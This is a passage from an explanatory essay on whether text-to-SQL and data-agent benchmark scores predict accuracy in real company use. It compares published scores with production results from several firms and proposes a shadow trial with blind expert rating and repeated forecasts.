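| Type of request | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Joins | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Multi-step questions | 30% | 10% | 40% |

The test score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 84%. Reweighting by the workload's shares gives a forecast of 0.2 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 63%.

*A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (Abedini, 2026) presents a tool that does much of this work for text-to-SQL. The tool sorts queries by structure into six categories and 36 subcategories and reports a score for each. It can also match the test's mix of queries to a mix the user chooses or to the mix in SQLShare, a record of queries that people ran on a public service.

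The calculation assumes that the system is as accurate on each type of request in deployment as it was in the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that inferring a model's future errors from its score always requires such an assumption, and that whoever makes the inference has to state and defend it.

Baidu's figures show how badly a benchmark can fail to predict deployed performance. DIN-SQL with DeepSeek-R1 got 61.7% of BIRD's queries right, but only 6.0% of those from the Baidu business line. The difference in query types explains at most a small part of this drop. By DIN-SQL's own classifier, 23% of BIRD's queries need no join, 65% have joins and 12% are nested, compared with 9%, 77% and 14% for Baidu. Lian et al. don't report accuracy for each group, but any three accuracies that average 61.7% over BIRD's mix must average between 55% and 73% over Baidu's.

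Almost all of that fall therefore came from differences within each type, such as wider tables, company jargon, the ClickHouse dialect and perhaps a stricter answer key, rather than from the mix of types. Sorting requests by the shape of their SQL is convenient, but categories are useful only if accuracy within each one stays stable from the test to the workload. Sorting by whether a question depends on an unwritten business rule would probably work better than sorting by whether its query has a join.

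The forecast also fails when the workload includes a type of task that the test lacks. LinkedIn's team learned after launch that people wanted help with more than writing queries, and fixing broken queries became one of the most popular requests. A forecast for query writing alone doesn't cover those requests.

Reweighting also makes the result less certain. If the test above had 100 questions, its ten multi-step ones would count for 40% of the forecast, and the margin of error would grow from about 6 points on the original 84% to about 13 points on the reweighted 63%.

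### Public scores beside production reports

Companies that publish results from their own data rarely measure the same thing as the benchmark they cite. CoeusBI scored 71.4% on BIRD and 86.5% on Baidu's single questions, which could suggest that BIRD underestimates it. The CoeusBI paper also reports that the system handles 95.3% of production queries end to end, but this figure counts every query the system could express and run, whether or not the answer was right. If CoeusBI answered 86.5% of production requests correctly, as it did in the test, about nine in a hundred would get a wrong answer with no error message. This estimate is rough because the production system uses a different model from the ones tested.

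Baidu also ran a three-week experiment in which it randomly assigned 50 analysts, half to CoeusBI and half to their old tools. The CoeusBI group took 55.7% less time per query on average. Random assignment makes the time saving credible, but the saving doesn't show whether the answers were accurate, because analysts also save time when they accept wrong answers without question.

On BEAVER, 200 of the 209 queries (95.7%) from the system that Akgül and colleagues built from Amazon's query logs ran without an error. This headline figure doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't be compared with the best published accuracy on BEAVER, 11.4%. On the 114 questions with essentially one right answer, language-model judges rated the system's query at least as good as the gold one only about 30% of the time. Inside Amazon, the two engineers preferred this system 70% to 10% over one that picks tables by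 similarity of wording. That preference doesn't predict the system's accuracy, because a system that is right 40% of the time would win such a comparison against one that is right 15% of the time.

InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (2026) is a Chinese account of building a data agent at an unnamed company. The team started in 2024 with high hopes because the best systems scored 85 to 91% on Spider. It built a first version in under a week, with an index of about a million tables. But on an internal test, which the team had simplified, that version got fewer than 40% of the queries right, and only 50 to 60% were valid SQL.

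At about the same time, GPT-4o was getting around 10% on Spider 2.0, so the company's own result lay between the scores on two public benchmarks, far from both. The internal test was flawed too, with only fifty-odd questions and little resemblance to production. Even after tuning raised the score, the team was unwilling to release the agent based on that test.

Scores on a benchmark and on business data sometimes agree. *SQLord* reports 87.4% on Spider and 86.5% on 6,000 question-and-query pairs from two business settings. Its developers built the system for this kind of company data, so the match probably reflects their tuning as much as any predictive power in Spider.

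OpenAI launched its Data agent on 10 September 2026 without a published benchmark. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) describes a product that connects to a company's data, investigates what changed and builds dashboards. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that OpenAI has compared the agent internally with its own data tools to confirm that it does as well, but gives no figure. An OpenAI manager told Kerner that everyone at the company can now answer any data question without help. That describes how many people use the tools but not how often the answers are right.

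| System | Public score | Result on the company's own data | What the company's figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoeusBI, Baidu | 71.4% on BIRD | 86.5% | Matches the key, or two of three administrators accept it |
| XiYan-SQL at Baidu | 73.3% on BIRD | 42.7% | The same |
| Amazon's log-based system | 95.7% of queries run, on BEAVER | Preferred 70% to 10% | Engineers' choice between two systems |
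| First version of the Chinese agent | 85–91% on Spider, by other systems | Below 40% | Execution accuracy on a simplified test |
| SQLord | 87.4% on Spider | 86.5% | Execution accuracy |
| LinkedIn's chatbot | None | 53% | Experts rate the answer 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| OpenAI's Data agent | None | No figure | Parity with OpenAI's internal tools |

A buyer who relied on the public scores in this table would have overestimated XiYan-SQL by 31 points and underestimated CoeusBI by 15, so a missing benchmark score is less of a loss than it may seem.

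No published study appears to compare the benchmark scores of several text-to-SQL or spreadsheet systems with their outcomes in everyday use. Baidu compared several systems on questions from production, but only in a test. Its trial with analysts measured real use, but of only one system. A study of several systems in real use would need perhaps ten of them handling the same live requests, and companies have little reason to deploy systems they don't intend to keep.

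Somewhat more evidence exists outside data work. Before release, the Chinese delivery company Meituan ran versions of its shopping assistant on 2,000 production requests, with real calls to its live services. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the version with the best scores also did better in a human audit and in an online experiment with users. The scores came before the online results, as a predictive test requires, but the developers were evaluating their own system.

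### A shadow trial

A company can run a smaller version of the missing study. In a shadow trial, the new system receives the same live requests as the staff who now answer them, but nobody acts on its answers.

1. Write down the forecast before the trial starts.
2. Run the system on live requests for a few weeks.
3. Have experts rate the answers without knowing where they came from.
4. Compare the ratings with the forecast, type by type.
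5. Repeat the trial after every substantial change.

The forecast should name the outcome, its expected level and, if there are several systems, their expected order. "63% of requests answered correctly, with system A ahead of system B" is enough. The forecast should be written down together with the decision rule, for example that the company will launch only above 70%, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

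The live run should use every request from the chosen channel, or a random sample, in its original wording. The system has to query the data as they stood when the analyst answered. The trial also needs a rule for scoring the system's clarifying questions, since no user is there to answer them. It can count them as a separate result, neither right nor wrong, and have an expert judge whether each question was worth asking.

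Before experts rate the answers, somebody puts the system's and the analyst's into the same format, removes the names and shuffles the order. The experts rate both because analysts make mistakes too. If they accept 85% of the analysts' answers, a system at 80% is close to current practice, though it would look poor against an assumed 100%. Two raters can do most of the work, with a third joining to discuss disagreements. Going by Merkle's experience, nearly one answer in five may need that discussion.

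Automatic scoring can extend the sample once experts have rated part of it. In BADGER's method, a language model matches the columns of two query results, and a fixed program then compares the cells. The method agreed with the experts' verdicts on Merkle's 150 questions at a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed among themselves at about 0.75 on a similar scale. The method needs a reference query, and in a shadow trial the analyst's query can serve as the reference if an expert has accepted it.

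Suppose the company with the 63% forecast runs 200 live requests and gets this:

| Type of request | Forecast share | Forecast accuracy | Live requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 20% | 95% | 50 | 46 (92%) |
| Joins | 40% | 80% | 70 | 43 (61%) |
| Multi-step questions | 40% | 30% | 80 | 23 (29%) |
| All | | 63% | 200 | 112 (56%) |

The result is 7 points below the forecast, and joins account for 6.5 of those points. The change in the mix of requests doesn't explain the gap, because applying the forecast accuracies to the live mix gives 64%. If the original test had 30 join questions, the fall in join accuracy from 80% to 61% is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The company should next read the 27 failed join requests. If most of them involve a table that the test never used, it should add questions on that table to the test and perhaps a description of the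 table to the system's context.

A shadow trial can't show what people do with the answers, so the last stage is a limited release. *CARE* (2026) describes a careful one for customer-service agents. The new system serves part of the traffic while the old one serves the rest, and the developers track how often each hands a case to staff, without assuming that a handoff is a failure. Traffic should be assigned to the two systems at random.

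*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compares 1,508 sessions each on a new and an old customer-service agent and finds reviewed accuracy of 89.5% for the new agent and 79.0% for the old one. It calls the comparison descriptive because users reached the two systems through different entry points. People who try the new entry point may bring easier questions.

The trial needs to be repeated because the conditions that made the forecast accurate keep changing. The vendor replaces the model, someone renames a table, or a new department starts asking questions. Rerunning the trial on 100 recent requests will catch a large drop in performance.

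The reruns also produce a set of forecasts paired with results, which published research lacks. If the test forecast 63%, 70% and 74% for three successive versions and they scored 56%, 64% and 66% in use, it overestimates by about 7 points. A fourth version that scores 78% on the test will probably get about 71% in use, as long as the requests stay similar.
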